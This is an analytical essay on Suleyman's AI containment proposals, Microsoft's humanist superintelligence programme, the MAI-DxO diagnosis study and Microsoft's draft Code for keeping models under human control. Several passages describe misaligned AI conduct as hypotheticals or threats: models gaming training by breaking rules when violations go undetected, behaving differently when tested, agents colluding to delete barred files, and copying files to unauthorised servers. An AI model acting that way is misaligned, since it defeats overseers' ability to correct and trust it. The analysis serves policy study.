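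In 2023 Suleyman was "pretty confident" that open models, which anyone can download and run, would stay two to three years behind the best ones for at least five years. The evidence since then is against him. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier, and DeepSeek reported using H800 chips to train the model on which it built R1. Test scores can overstate how useful a model is in practice, and one release doesn't establish the usual gap, but four months is much shorter than the two to three years he predicted.

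The controls have also been hard to keep in place. Gordon cites a report that in 2023 Chinese companies were buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to get ahead of new restrictions. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the case of the H20, another chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, which is valuable for running models after training. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China, then dropped the ban after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. His argument is self-interested but has some merit, since a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them, though accepting it means giving up the delay that the controls provide.

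Even strict export controls can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. They also do little about synthetic biology, because a DNA synthesiser on a garage bench doesn't need a warehouse of advanced chips. And they leave laboratories in the country that imposes them free to develop AI as fast as they like. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* places export controls among the measures that boost dominant American AI firms in the name of the national interest. If that is their main purpose, they will widen America's lead without giving anyone more time to work on safety, unless those in the lead choose to use some of it for that work.

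### Builders and businesses

Suleyman thinks AI's critics should help to build it. He told 80,000 Hours that people who don't work with the latest systems will always be a couple of years behind in understanding the dangers. This step requires critics to take the jobs and companies to listen to them, and it fails if the critics join without changing anything. The interview gives some reason to expect that failure. The interviewer, Wiblin, asked why laboratories that employ both worried and unworried people run so smoothly, and suggested that both groups want to be at the frontier, the worried ones so that they can study it. Suleyman said that was "exactly right". If so, hiring critics may not slow a laboratory down.

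The companies would also have to change, so that safety is profitable or at least has some protection from the pursuit of profit. Suleyman has tried to make such changes and acknowledges how hard they are. He and his co-founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. Later, Google appointed an outside ethics board of nine people, who had no legal power to block anything. One was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and campaigners objected to her past remarks about gay and transgender people. By Suleyman's account, three other members stood down, then she did, and the board ended within a week. He had also been trying to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. Alphabet, Google's parent company, "got cold feet" after seeing what happened to the board.

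He blames the campaigners, and they did end that board. But Alphabet could abandon the bigger plan only because it owned DeepMind. A hybrid company that needs billions from investors will have the same problem unless its founders decide who has final authority before they take the money.

### Governments and treaties

Governments would have to understand AI much better than they do, so they would need to hire well-paid experts and build some technology themselves. They would then license the most advanced systems. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reports that he was trying to persuade both Silicon Valley and Washington of this. A licensed developer would have to assess risks, keep records and monitor its systems after release. Suleyman would also move taxes from labour towards capital. The US taxes labour at an average of 25 per cent but equipment and software at 5 per cent, and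 this difference rewards firms for replacing workers.

Suleyman himself gives the main reasons the plan might fail: laws lag behind the technology, and regulators have fewer resources than the companies. Gordon reports that in 2023 he rated the odds of American legislation "very low". Licensing could also protect companies like his from smaller rivals. He conceded a similar point to 80,000 Hours when he argued for limits on open models, calling his position "a bit of a total conflict of interest" but insisting he was right.

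Internationally, Suleyman wants a treaty on the scale of the nuclear one and, to begin with, an AI Audit Authority that would monitor developers without building or regulating anything itself. States would have to admit its inspectors and share what they know with rivals. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI projects around the world. An audit authority could help with detection, but it would have no power to punish violations. Suleyman is more hopeful. In a 2023 essay with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, summarised in GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it’s too late*, he said states could learn to govern AI in time.

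### Culture, movements and the narrow path

Suleyman also asks the industry to be open about its failures. He says technology companies boast about embracing failure when a product flops, but not when it leaks private data or hurts someone. He told 80,000 Hours that laboratories should tell one another confidentially about security flaws and publish them after about sixty days. The delay matters because a full account of how a safeguard failed could also show others how to break it. Lawyers and investors will usually advise a company to say nothing, so openness probably depends on laws that require disclosure or protect those who disclose. Suleyman also wants scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to stop publishing everything by default.

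Public movements are supposed to push all these people into acting. Suleyman suggests citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate on policy. He concedes that when people say "we" must do something about technology, there is no "functional 'we'" to do it, and says that people should build one. Mitcham and Fuchs complain that his "we" means the authors in one place and all of humanity in another. The public, once organised, might also mostly demand cheaper and better chatbots.

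The last step is to make the others fit together, so that societies can keep to the "narrow path" between openness and closure. 80,000 Hours summarizes this step as not relying too much on delay and looking for a new, fairly stable balance. Suleyman says the path never ends, and that one misstep is enough to fall off it. No institution in the plan has the job of checking that the steps fit, and two of them already clash. Suleyman called the chip controls "a declaration of economic war" and expected China to retaliate, yet the treaty needs China's signature. His 2024 essay says containment sets people against their tools, not one power against another, but the choke point the US has actually used is a weapon in a contest between powers.

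### Red lines

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that two capabilities "should give us pause for thought". One is autonomy, in which developers design a model to set its own goals, learn to use any tool and act without human oversight. The other is recursive self-improvement. He said Inflection was working on neither, and that when the time came to step back from them, he would do so and "we should" too.

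This is a statement of intent. A red line, like a speed limit, needs a measurable threshold that people know in advance and a penalty for crossing it. Suleyman gave no measure of how much autonomy is too much and no penalty, and he left each developer to judge when the time had come. His rule against helping amateurs build weapons is much firmer, and an auditor could test whether a model gives such help.

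The difference comes from his timetable. He expected misuse to come first and runaway models to be about ten years off, though he warned that he could only forecast in rough blocks of time. Training a much larger chatbot therefore didn't worry him. But if the limit is left until later, a developer may want the capability by then. Two years after the interview, he was saying that Microsoft should pursue recursive self-improvement.

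### Coordination, delay and surveillance

Most of the steps are modest individually, and *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, a review in Diplomatic Courier, calls them "generally sensible". The harder problem is who would get everyone to take them. In the first three quarters of the book, Suleyman argues that rivalry, profit and openness push people to build whatever they can. But his plan needs rival states to sign treaties, companies to forgo profits and researchers to keep secrets. Either he has overstated those incentives or the steps won't happen.

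Suleyman partly accepts this. He writes that containment is "not possible in our current world", so the ten steps are partly a description of how the world would have to change. When someone compared limits on open models to stopping the rain by catching it in your hands, he told Wiblin that the comparison was "absolutely spot on", but that people still had to have the conversation. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to give up, but it leaves open where to start. The most promising place is probably where the fewest people have to agree. A handful of companies make the most capable models, and a few more supply their chips, so an agreement among them would need only dozens of signatures, but it would get harder every year as the technology got cheaper.

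Choke points have the same problem. The delay they create is useful only if somebody uses it, and Suleyman acknowledges this by listing uses for the time, including testing the off switch, building defences and passing laws. If a control holds China back for a year and no one does any of those things, the world faces the same danger a year later. Suleyman's 2024 essay calls containment "the first critical step" rather than the final answer to technology's problems. The book sets a harder goal, since its ten steps are supposed to keep technology under control indefinitely.

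Enforcement could also go too far. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment* quotes a passage in which Suleyman accepts that limiting the spread of dangerous technology "means real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders". He expects some people to see this as American arrogance, "perhaps rightly", and says he isn't always sure where the right balance is. But he thinks screening all DNA synthesis would not unduly restrict civil liberties.

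Suleyman is right that some controls intrude much less than others. Screening DNA orders or licensing a few giant laboratories means watching companies, whereas policing models that run on home computers would mean watching everybody. The plan relies on the first kind of control, which works while the technology is expensive. But Suleyman himself argues from history that useful technologies get cheap. As that happens, these controls will catch less, and governments will be tempted to start watching everybody.

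Governments can also use licensing in ways its designers didn't intend. Gordon describes rules that China adopted in 2023, under which a chatbot must pass a security review and uphold "core socialist values" before the public can use it. A regulator with the power to refuse a model that helps people make nerve gas can also refuse one that criticises the government. Suleyman's plan includes some protection against this, since audits, citizens' assemblies and public pressure could all check the regulator. These checks would have to be in place before the regulator became powerful, but the list of steps doesn't say so.

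### What governments and companies have tried since 2023

Chip controls have been tried the longest, with the reversals already described. The scale audit was tried only briefly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained models using more than a certain amount of computing power, and to share their safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has not created the licences that Suleyman wanted.

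Britain and the European Union went further on audits. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, but it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk, an approach Suleyman had praised. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, which makes part of the openness about failure he called for a legal duty.

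Treaties have made the least progress. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, but it was not binding and created no inspectors. Companies have mostly written their own rules, as Microsoft did in its draft Code. In September 2026, while the industry was arguing about slowing down, Suleyman called on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety.

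## What does the humanist superintelligence programme promise to build and to give up?

Most of the ten steps in *The Coming Wave* depended on people Suleyman had no authority over, such as legislators, rival companies and foreign governments. The programme he announced on 6 November 2025 concerns his own laboratory, where containment requires him to give something up. He described it in an essay published that day, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, and added to it in interviews and posts over the next two months.

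### The essay

In the essay, Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence (HSI) as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". He adds that the systems should "tend towards the domain specific", meaning that each should work on one kind of problem, and that they should not have "high degrees of autonomy". These are separate restrictions on the systems' purpose, breadth and independence. An AI that serves people could still be completely general, and a narrow one could still act without supervision, as automated trading programs do. Nearly every AI company says that its products serve people, so that promise hardly distinguishes Microsoft, but the limits on breadth and independence could.

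He is also committed to putting people first and to accelerating technology, "but in that order", which he explains as avoiding harm and then speeding up. As a strict rule, this is very demanding. If a diagnostic system would save 10,000 lives a year but had a small chance of causing some harm that another year's work would rule out, Microsoft would have to wait, and 10,000 people would die. Elsewhere in the essay, Suleyman uses a looser test, whether a technology will do "much more good than harm", which such a system might pass immediately. The two rules agree when the possible harm is a permanent loss of human control, because hardly any benefit would make up for that. He probably has this case in mind.

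Suleyman asks how anyone will contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. Because such a system keeps changing, every laboratory, startup and government would have to keep containing and aligning it forever. He says that nobody he has met, whether developer, safety researcher or policy expert, has "a reassuring answer", and he invites readers to rebut him. It's unusual for an executive to write this while launching a superintelligence team.

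Yet Suleyman also says that HSI will always serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, he can keep that promise only if HSI is a different kind of system that avoids the unsolved problem. He claims that it is, because he envisages a series of focused systems and so thinks HSI "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges". The programme's safety therefore depends on keeping those systems limited.

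His own examples make the limit on breadth harder to keep. The three applications he names are medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. Clean energy ranges from battery materials to fusion, but an engineer could still say what falls outside it. The companion would teach, organise, advise and comfort people, and it is hard to think of a request it would have to refuse as outside its field. A week later, on the *Silicon Valley Girl* podcast, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said that a "personal humanist superintelligence" would take over much of people's browsing, planning and booking.

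Suleyman (2025) was firmer in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, a shorter article for the opinion service Project Syndicate, where he wrote that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence". If he meant it, the companion doesn't belong in the programme.

### The medical system

Suleyman cites a system called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) as evidence that narrow superintelligence is within reach. He writes in the essay that it reached 85 per cent on the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that human doctors "max out at about 20%", and that doctors need many more expensive tests. The figures come from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen authors, including Suleyman.

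The researchers turned 304 consecutive published cases into a diagnosis game. The player, a doctor or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the player asks for, and makes up a plausible result if the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention. Another model marks the diagnosis out of five, and a four counts as correct because the patient would get much the same treatment. The researchers also add up what the visits and tests would cost. They kept the 56 newest cases out of the system's development, partly because most were published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised those answers.

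The human players were 21 doctors from Britain and the United States, with a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, although many patients like those in the cases would normally end up with a specialist. The doctors played by text chat, on only the 56 newest cases, and spent about 12 minutes on each. The researchers barred them from search engines, chatbots and online medical sources because the published answers are on the internet.

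| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (56 newest cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 with brief instructions | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, cheapest of these versions | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, standard version | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures cover all 304 cases and the doctors saw only 56 of them, but that doesn't explain the gap, because MAI-DxO got 83.9 per cent on those 56. The essay's account of the result is still wrong in two ways. Twenty per cent was the doctors' average, and the best of them got 41 per cent. Suleyman also combines the accuracy of one version with the lower spending of another, since the version that reached 85.5 per cent spent more than twice as much per patient as the doctors did.

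The doctors were also at a disadvantage, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. They couldn't consult textbooks online, ask colleagues or refer hard cases to a specialist, as they would in ordinary practice, while the models had been trained on a great deal of medical literature. None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the researchers could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there. In December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft had systems that could diagnose "any rare condition found in the literature". The most accurate version had missed about one case in seven, and when he spoke, independent reviewers were still examining the work and clinical trials had not begun.

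More important for the programme, MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one general-purpose language model play a panel of five doctors, not a medical model that Microsoft's researchers trained. One doctor ranks the most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to waste and a fifth checks the work. The researchers developed the instructions mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then ran them on models from several companies, including Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points. The most accurate model without the panel, o3, already had most of the skill. The standard version of the panel added only 3.3 points to its accuracy, which was not statistically significant, though it cut costs by 40 per cent.

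Nori and colleagues think the leading models beat individual doctors on these cases because the models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. So Suleyman's evidence for narrow superintelligence is mostly evidence of what general models can do.

Such a system is easier to contain in use, but the model behind it is no easier to contain. A hospital could install MAI-DxO as a tool that can only ask, test and diagnose, with no way to send an email, spend money or run a program. Those limits would contain the tool, just as a spending limit on her ordering agent protected the restaurant owner. But somebody had to build o3 first, and a model that can diagnose a rare cancer can also write software. Using it only for medicine in a hospital doesn't prevent what might go wrong while a company trains such a model or after a thief copies it.

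DeepMind's AlphaGo, by contrast, plays Go better than any human and can do nothing else, whoever gets hold of it. If Microsoft built a medical system like AlphaGo, Suleyman's claim would hold for the model itself, but his only worked example supports it just for the product.

### What Microsoft would give up

If the limit on breadth is soft, most of the restraint has to come from the limit on autonomy. On the podcast, Suleyman said that a superintelligence that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts independently of people would be very hard to contain or align and "should be the anti-goal".

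He is not giving up the individual abilities, however. In the same conversation he predicted teams of agents that would do more and more tasks, arguably autonomously, and Microsoft was already pursuing recursive self-improvement. He seems to reject only the combination of these abilities in a system that nobody supervises. This matters because a company can add abilities one at a time and reach the anti-goal only with the last one, when it would already have a nearly finished product and customers waiting for it.

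He also varies how much autonomy he rules out. In the essay he rules out "high degrees" of it, while in the Project Syndicate article, as republished by interest.co.nz, he promises to avoid "at all costs" an entity with "total autonomy". An agent that works alone for a month and reports to its manager on the last day has high but not total autonomy, so Microsoft could build it under the article's wording but not under the essay's.

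Suleyman is clearer that developers will have to give up some capability to keep people in control. He told Albergotti that he accepts this even though he is an accelerationist who wants to go as fast as possible. He called it "a very tough tradeoff" because humanity had never had to make one like it. That is an odd claim, since *The Coming Wave*, which he co-wrote, discusses nuclear non-proliferation and the Montreal Protocol.

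The most concrete example in Albergotti's report is about how AI models communicate with each other. Models compute with long columns of numbers, and two models could in principle exchange these instead of writing sentences. That might well be faster, but no engineer could read the exchange. A developer who requires models to communicate in words loses some speed but gets a record that people can check.

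Suleyman has not given up the aim of matching or beating people at everything. In the essay he says humanist superintelligence is not "designed to beat all humans at all tasks". But a month later he told Bloomberg that, since Microsoft had revised its contract with OpenAI, his team could work on methods with the potential to exceed human performance "at all tasks". He called this "a shift for us".

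### The December pledge

Suleyman made the firmest commitment in a December 2025 interview for Bloomberg's *The Mishal Husain Show*. He said that Microsoft would not "continue to develop a system that has the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system "will remain safe".

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) quoted the pledge without the condition and described it as a promise to halt work that posed a threat to people. This reverses the burden of proof and makes the pledge much less strict than it is in Suleyman's own words. If a model in training started copying files to a server that nobody had told it to use, and the engineers couldn't work out why, Bloomberg Law's version would let them carry on while they investigated because nobody had shown that the model was a threat, whereas Suleyman's would require them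 to stop because nobody had shown that it was safe.

Applying the pledge depends partly on judging whether a system could run away. Suleyman gave Bloomberg three warning signs: systems that set their own goals, improve their own code or act autonomously. He saw no evidence of them yet and expected them to emerge within five years, or perhaps ten. All three come in degrees. For example, a program that corrects a typing error in its own code has improved it, but that doesn't make it a runaway system. Suleyman did not say how much of any of them would bring the pledge into force.

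The other judgement is whether Microsoft has proved that the system will remain safe, and testing can't prove that. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 failures a day. This estimate also assumes that the system behaves the same way outside the tests, which is risky because it may be able to tell when someone is testing it.

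Mishal Husain, the presenter, then asked Suleyman whether he would hold back the release of a superintelligence tool until he was confident that people could control it, and he answered, "Yeah, I think that's right." This standard is easier to meet than the one in his first answer, because confidence requires much less than proof and release comes after development. A laboratory that followed it could work on a dangerous system for years, as long as it didn't release it. The pledge is therefore close to a ban if his first answer is taken literally, but close to ordinary product safety under the second.

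Microsoft is the judge of both what it promises to build and what it promises to give up. In the essay, Suleyman asks who should assess whether people might lose control, and whether developers are working for humanity or for AI, "and who gets to judge?" He answers neither question. The pledge included no test, threshold, outside arbiter or penalty. He told Bloomberg that as the three capabilities approach, companies should accept more audits and declare how close they are. He still wanted international bodies for AI like those for financial stability and climate change, but he saw no need for emergency regulation. Microsoft's draft Code, which followed nine months later, was its first attempt to fill some of these gaps.

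The same interview included an example of why an outside judge might help. Microsoft at first said it had no evidence that the Israeli government had broken its terms of service. After the *Guardian* reported that Israel's military might be using Microsoft's services for mass surveillance, the company cut off some of them. Suleyman said he was grateful for the reporting. The case involved a customer's conduct, not an AI system escaping control, but Microsoft was checking compliance itself and journalists found what it had missed.

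By November 2026 he had added a second condition for stopping. He wrote on X that if consciousness started to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop developing AI until they could design it out, the L.A. Times reported. He committed only to making that call. It would also be hard to know when the condition had been met. Anthropic regards the consciousness of its models as an open question and points to signs of introspection in them, while Suleyman sees no evidence of consciousness. They could examine the same model and disagree about whether to stop.

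### Containment before alignment

On 7 January 2026 Suleyman wrote on X that the industry was "putting the cart before the horse" by talking so much about alignment, and that "You can't steer something you can't control." According to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026), he said that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely". According to The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is*, his point was that containment has to come first. In December he had called containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites" without ranking them.

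There is a good argument for putting limits before alignment. Engineers can test a limit by trying to break it, but to check alignment they have to find out what a system is aiming at. A system that has learnt to please its examiners may look aligned when it isn't. If the limits hold, engineers can also discover a misaligned system while there is still time to correct it.

The slogan overstates the case, since a sledge without brakes can still be steered. The larger difficulty is that a superintelligence might get round its limits, and its developers would then also have to rely on its willingness to comply. Suleyman would presumably reply that nobody should build such a system until they have solved this problem. But that reply relies on the December pledge, and therefore on Microsoft's judgement of what counts as a solution.

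In all these statements, containment applies to a particular AI. He told the podcast's host, Marina Mogilko, that containment meant making sure that AIs "have limited scope and check in with you". In 2023 he had used the word for whole technologies, telling Axios that aircraft were an example of successful containment because they are strictly licensed, and that the thinking behind export controls could also limit who develops the most powerful AI at home. In an earlier essay, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, he described the usual proposal for containment as one enforceable framework for everyone from armies and technology giants to university research groups, and he was doubtful even about that.

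Suleyman's use of cars as an example shows how far his meaning of containment has moved. In the book he dismissed the argument that regulation would tame AI as it had tamed cars, but on the podcast he used it himself. He listed seat belts, speed limits and driver education as the sort of rules that would make AI agents work for people, and in December he told Bloomberg that cars "only work" because of such rules. The rules made each car safer while the number of cars kept rising, so they succeeded if containment means making each machine safe, but not if it means that a society could still do without the machines.

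Suleyman still thinks containment must extend beyond Microsoft. He warns in the essay that every government and startup must take part, including "crazy garage tinkerers". He also admits to a collective action problem, in which developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster than careful ones. But the programme governs only what Microsoft builds. He can carry it out himself, but it can affect other developers only by example or persuasion.

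### The case for the programme and the case against

The best argument for the programme is that most of what people want from AI doesn't require the kind of system Suleyman refuses to build. Diagnosing a patient correctly or designing a lighter battery can be done without a machine that chooses its own goals and rewrites itself unsupervised. If that is right, a developer can give up the most dangerous kind of system without losing much, and Suleyman's hope of getting "almost all the benefits" while avoiding the most extreme risks is reasonable. He has also said all this in public, on behalf of one of the world's largest companies, so employees, journalists and regulators can quote it back to him.

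Some people think even a modest sacrifice is too much. Albergotti quotes a manifesto in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says that any slowing of AI leads to deaths and that preventing a life-saving AI is "a form of murder". Suleyman can answer that he puts medicine first and would hold back only systems that might escape human control, and that the manifesto leaves out the deaths such systems might cause. But MAI-DxO weakens this answer, because if better diagnosis comes from better general models, slowing those models will slow medical progress too.

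Others will suspect the programme is branding. When Husain asked Suleyman whether he was using the humanist approach to set Microsoft apart, Suleyman cited the company's 50-year reputation for being careful and said humanist superintelligence was part of that. Albergotti points out that business customers want controllable software anyway, and would be happy with average intelligence if it were superhumanly reliable. What Suleyman presents as a sacrifice may therefore help Microsoft attract customers.

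Albergotti still thinks the concern is genuine, since Suleyman was talking about control long before ChatGPT. His motives may not matter much, because a company is more likely to keep a promise about control if control makes it money. The trouble will come when control and profit conflict. An agent that needs no supervision saves its buyer a salary, and some customers will pay more for it than for one that keeps asking permission.

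Narrowness will also be hard to keep. A general model that is limited to medicine only by its instructions becomes general again when someone leaves them out. Customers will also want systems to do more. A hospital that likes its diagnostic system will ask it to book tests, then write to patients, then manage the department's budget, and each request will be sensible. Suleyman could reply that the danger lies in what a system may do without approval, and that limits on its permissions can hold however many subjects it knows about. That seems right, but he would have to give up the claim that HSI is safer because it is domain-specific. The programme would then depend on permissions that Microsoft sets for its own products.

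Some critics think any superintelligence is the wrong goal. Albergotti notes that in October 2025 hundreds of prominent people, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a ban, and by November 2026 the L.A. Times was reporting that Senator Bernie Sanders had unveiled a bill to impose one. Their position is closer to Suleyman's than it looks, because his pledge, taken literally, also forbids a system that could run away until someone proves it safe. But a law would also bind his competitors, and courts or officials would decide whether a company had broken it.

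Glen Weyl, an economist in Microsoft's own research division, raised a more unusual objection in a talk thirteen days after the essay. He argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective systems, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). The MAI-DxO experiment separated them in this way. Nori and colleagues compared the machine working alone with doctors who had no tools. They did not test a doctor working with the machine, which is how a hospital would probably use it.

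Suleyman would say that he shares Weyl's goal, since he wants HSI to "support and grow human roles, not take them away". But he also told Bloomberg that machines will inevitably become better than people at most work within 20 or 30 years. If he is right, a doctor may eventually add nothing to the machine's diagnosis. Hospitals would then keep doctors involved only if someone decided they should, and would have to keep paying for that decision.

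## What rules has Microsoft written to keep its models under human control?

Microsoft's draft Code mostly covers how its models should behave and has little on when to stop building them, the subject of the December pledge. The company published the draft on 14 September 2026 and opened a consultation through Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026) describes the Code as a 15,000-word manifesto that can be summed up in five words, "People matter more than AI".

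Microsoft's code of conduct is mostly practical. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) calls it a training manual, intended first for the teams that train the MAI models. Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models, in an interview carried by The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. AI developers borrowed that word from Anthropic, which introduced a method called constitutional AI in 2022. In that method, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers then train the model on the improved answers. Microsoft may use a different method, but its purpose is also to turn written rules into consistent behaviour.

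### A draft that binds no model yet

Microsoft has not trained any of its current models on the Code. A six-week consultation on it ends on 26 October 2026, and Microsoft plans to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to develop models from 2027. The company has promised to publish a summary of what it learned and changed, but not to adopt any particular suggestion, according to SMARTmania's *Microsoft své AI přikázal, že se nikdy nesmí bránit vypnutí*. Microsoft describes the Code as a goal and says it does not guarantee how its models behave today.

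The Code applies only to models that Microsoft makes itself. It doesn't automatically cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, including OpenAI's. If an assistant sent one question to an MAI model and the next to an OpenAI model, the Code would apply only to the first answer, and the user probably wouldn't notice the difference.

Microsoft consulted specialists in law, ethics, philosophy and linguistics and held focus groups with members of the public. 杨's *集体踩刹车，微软加入OpenAI、Anthropic，表态放缓AI前沿开发* reports Suleyman as saying that the work had taken about five months and that the company published when it did because of the debate at the time over the pace of AI development. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes Microsoft asking the public "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?" and how to be more concrete about "human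 flourishing".

### Whose instructions win

Among sources of instruction, Microsoft ranks the Code first, then the policies of the operator (the organisation that puts the model into a product), and then the wishes of the user. Operators can change much of a model's default behaviour, and users can change what the operator leaves open to them. Neither can override the rules in the Absolute Constraints or the Human Control Requirements.

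The Absolute Constraints are mostly about harm that people might do with a model. A model must not help anyone with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with making or modifying other weapons. It must not carry out offensive cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale, produce child sexual abuse material or malicious deepfakes, help with unlawful or mass surveillance of civilians, or assist violence, terrorism or persecution. According to SMARTmania, the constraints also prohibit attempts to escape human oversight and erotic or romantic role-play. The ban on role-play probably reflects Microsoft's worry about people's attachment to machines and about its own reputation more than any fear of catastrophe.

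Outside the Absolute Constraints, the model has to weigh the possible harm of answering against the downside of refusing a legitimate request. It should consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, whether it could be reversed, and how directly the answer would contribute to it. For example, if a father asks which medicines in his bathroom cabinet are dangerous to a toddler, the model should answer. A poisoner could use the answer, but nearly everyone who asks wants to know what to lock away, and the leaflets in the boxes contain much the same information.

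The main reason to have absolute rules as well is that a model that weighs every request case by case can be persuaded by a false story. A user who wants a recipe for a nerve agent can invent a dying hostage, a government laboratory and a deadline, and each detail makes the request look more justified. Under a rule with no exceptions, the model refuses whatever the story, including in the rare case where it is true.

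Microsoft allows its MAI models to help with authorised defensive security work, which includes finding vulnerabilities, analysing malicious software, and developing and testing exploits to show that a weakness is real. Some organisations in defensive cybersecurity, public safety, national security and dual-use research (science that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends) may need abilities that the ordinary configuration doesn't offer, and Microsoft decides on those through a separate review. The fixed rules therefore restrict customers more than they restrict Microsoft, which decides who qualifies for the additional abilities.

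### The Human Control Requirements

The second group of fixed rules covers harm that a model might do on its own initiative. MAI models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must stay within their assigned task, which means not setting their own goals, giving themselves more access or getting round restrictions in the computer system where they work. Help Net Security also describes a principle of minimum privilege, under which a model uses only the access it needs for the task.

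A job that runs by itself must have a stopping condition that people agreed on beforehand, and once the model reaches it, the model needs new permission to start again. When instructions are unclear, the model must ask a person rather than guess in a way that widens its goal or access, according to Kiến Thức's *Microsoft siết quy tắc để AI không thể tự vượt quyền*.

In one example of how the rules fit together, a letting agency's IT department, the operator, sets up an MAI agent to copy tenants' files from an old server to a new one. The department's policy allows the agent to read the old server and write to the new one, forbids it to delete anything, and ends its authorisation at six o'clock. Priya, the office manager, is the user.

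1. Priya asks the agent to sort the files by building. Nothing in the Code or the IT department's policy forbids this, so it does.
2. She then asks it to delete the old copies to save space. The operator's policy outranks her, so the agent refuses and tells her why.
3. By half past five the copying is behind schedule. The agent finds an administrator's password in one of the files, and with it could use a much faster connection. Nobody gave it that access, so it leaves the password alone and reports it.
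4. At six o'clock a fifth of the files are still on the old server. Priya tells the agent to carry on. She can't extend an authorisation that the IT department set, so the agent stops, lists what it hasn't copied and fails the task.
5. Suppose the IT department had written in its policy that the agent must finish the job whatever happens and ignore anyone who tells it to stop. That instruction would have no force, because the Code outranks the operator on human control.

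The agent should also leave the finished copies where they are, and Microsoft tests for this directly. Undoing them to tidy up would be a new action that nobody requested, and a mistake could destroy files.

Stopping immediately isn't always safest. If someone interrupts an agent during a transfer between two accounts, and it stops after the money has left the first but before it reaches the second, the customer is left without the money. Engineers can avoid this by designing each step so that it either completes or doesn't happen at all, as banks already do with their databases. The rule about accepting interruption therefore places requirements on the surrounding software as well as on the model.

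The letting agency example had only one agent, and Microsoft admits that it needs help with cases involving many. A rule that each agent follows separately may not be enough to control the group. Suppose that agent A is not allowed to delete files and agent B is. If A asks B to delete the old copies and B agrees, neither has given itself new access, but together they have done what the IT department barred A from doing.

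### Failing the task

Microsoft wants its models to fail a task rather than break a rule, and to count any violation as a failure. This addresses one of the main ways AI agents go wrong. Developers often train an agent by rewarding it for completing tasks. If it completes more tasks by getting round a restriction, the training unintentionally teaches it to get round restrictions.

Suppose an agent finishes 70 per cent of its tasks when it obeys the rules and 90 per cent when it breaks them. If trainers reward only finished work, the agent earns more reward by breaking the rules. If they give no reward whenever they catch a violation, breaking the rules still earns more until they catch about 22 per cent of violations, because below that rate the agent gets more than 70 rewards per 100 tasks. How well the rule works therefore depends on how well trainers can see what the agent did.

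Tasks that the agent can't finish honestly create a further problem. If a violation and an honest failure both count simply as failures, an agent that is going to fail anyway loses nothing by cheating, and it gains whenever nobody notices. Trainers would have to penalize violations more heavily than honest failures. It would also help to give some credit to an agent that stops and explains that it can't do the job within the rules, as Priya's agent did at six o'clock.

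### Which of these rules are containment?

Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that Microsoft describes its models as subordinate, aligned and contained. The Code does much more for alignment than for containment, because training a model to accept shutdown doesn't force it to stop. Most of the Code is therefore what Suleyman called "asking nicely" in January, though Microsoft will train it into the model.

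For most of the Human Control Requirements, engineers could add a limit that would work even if the training failed:

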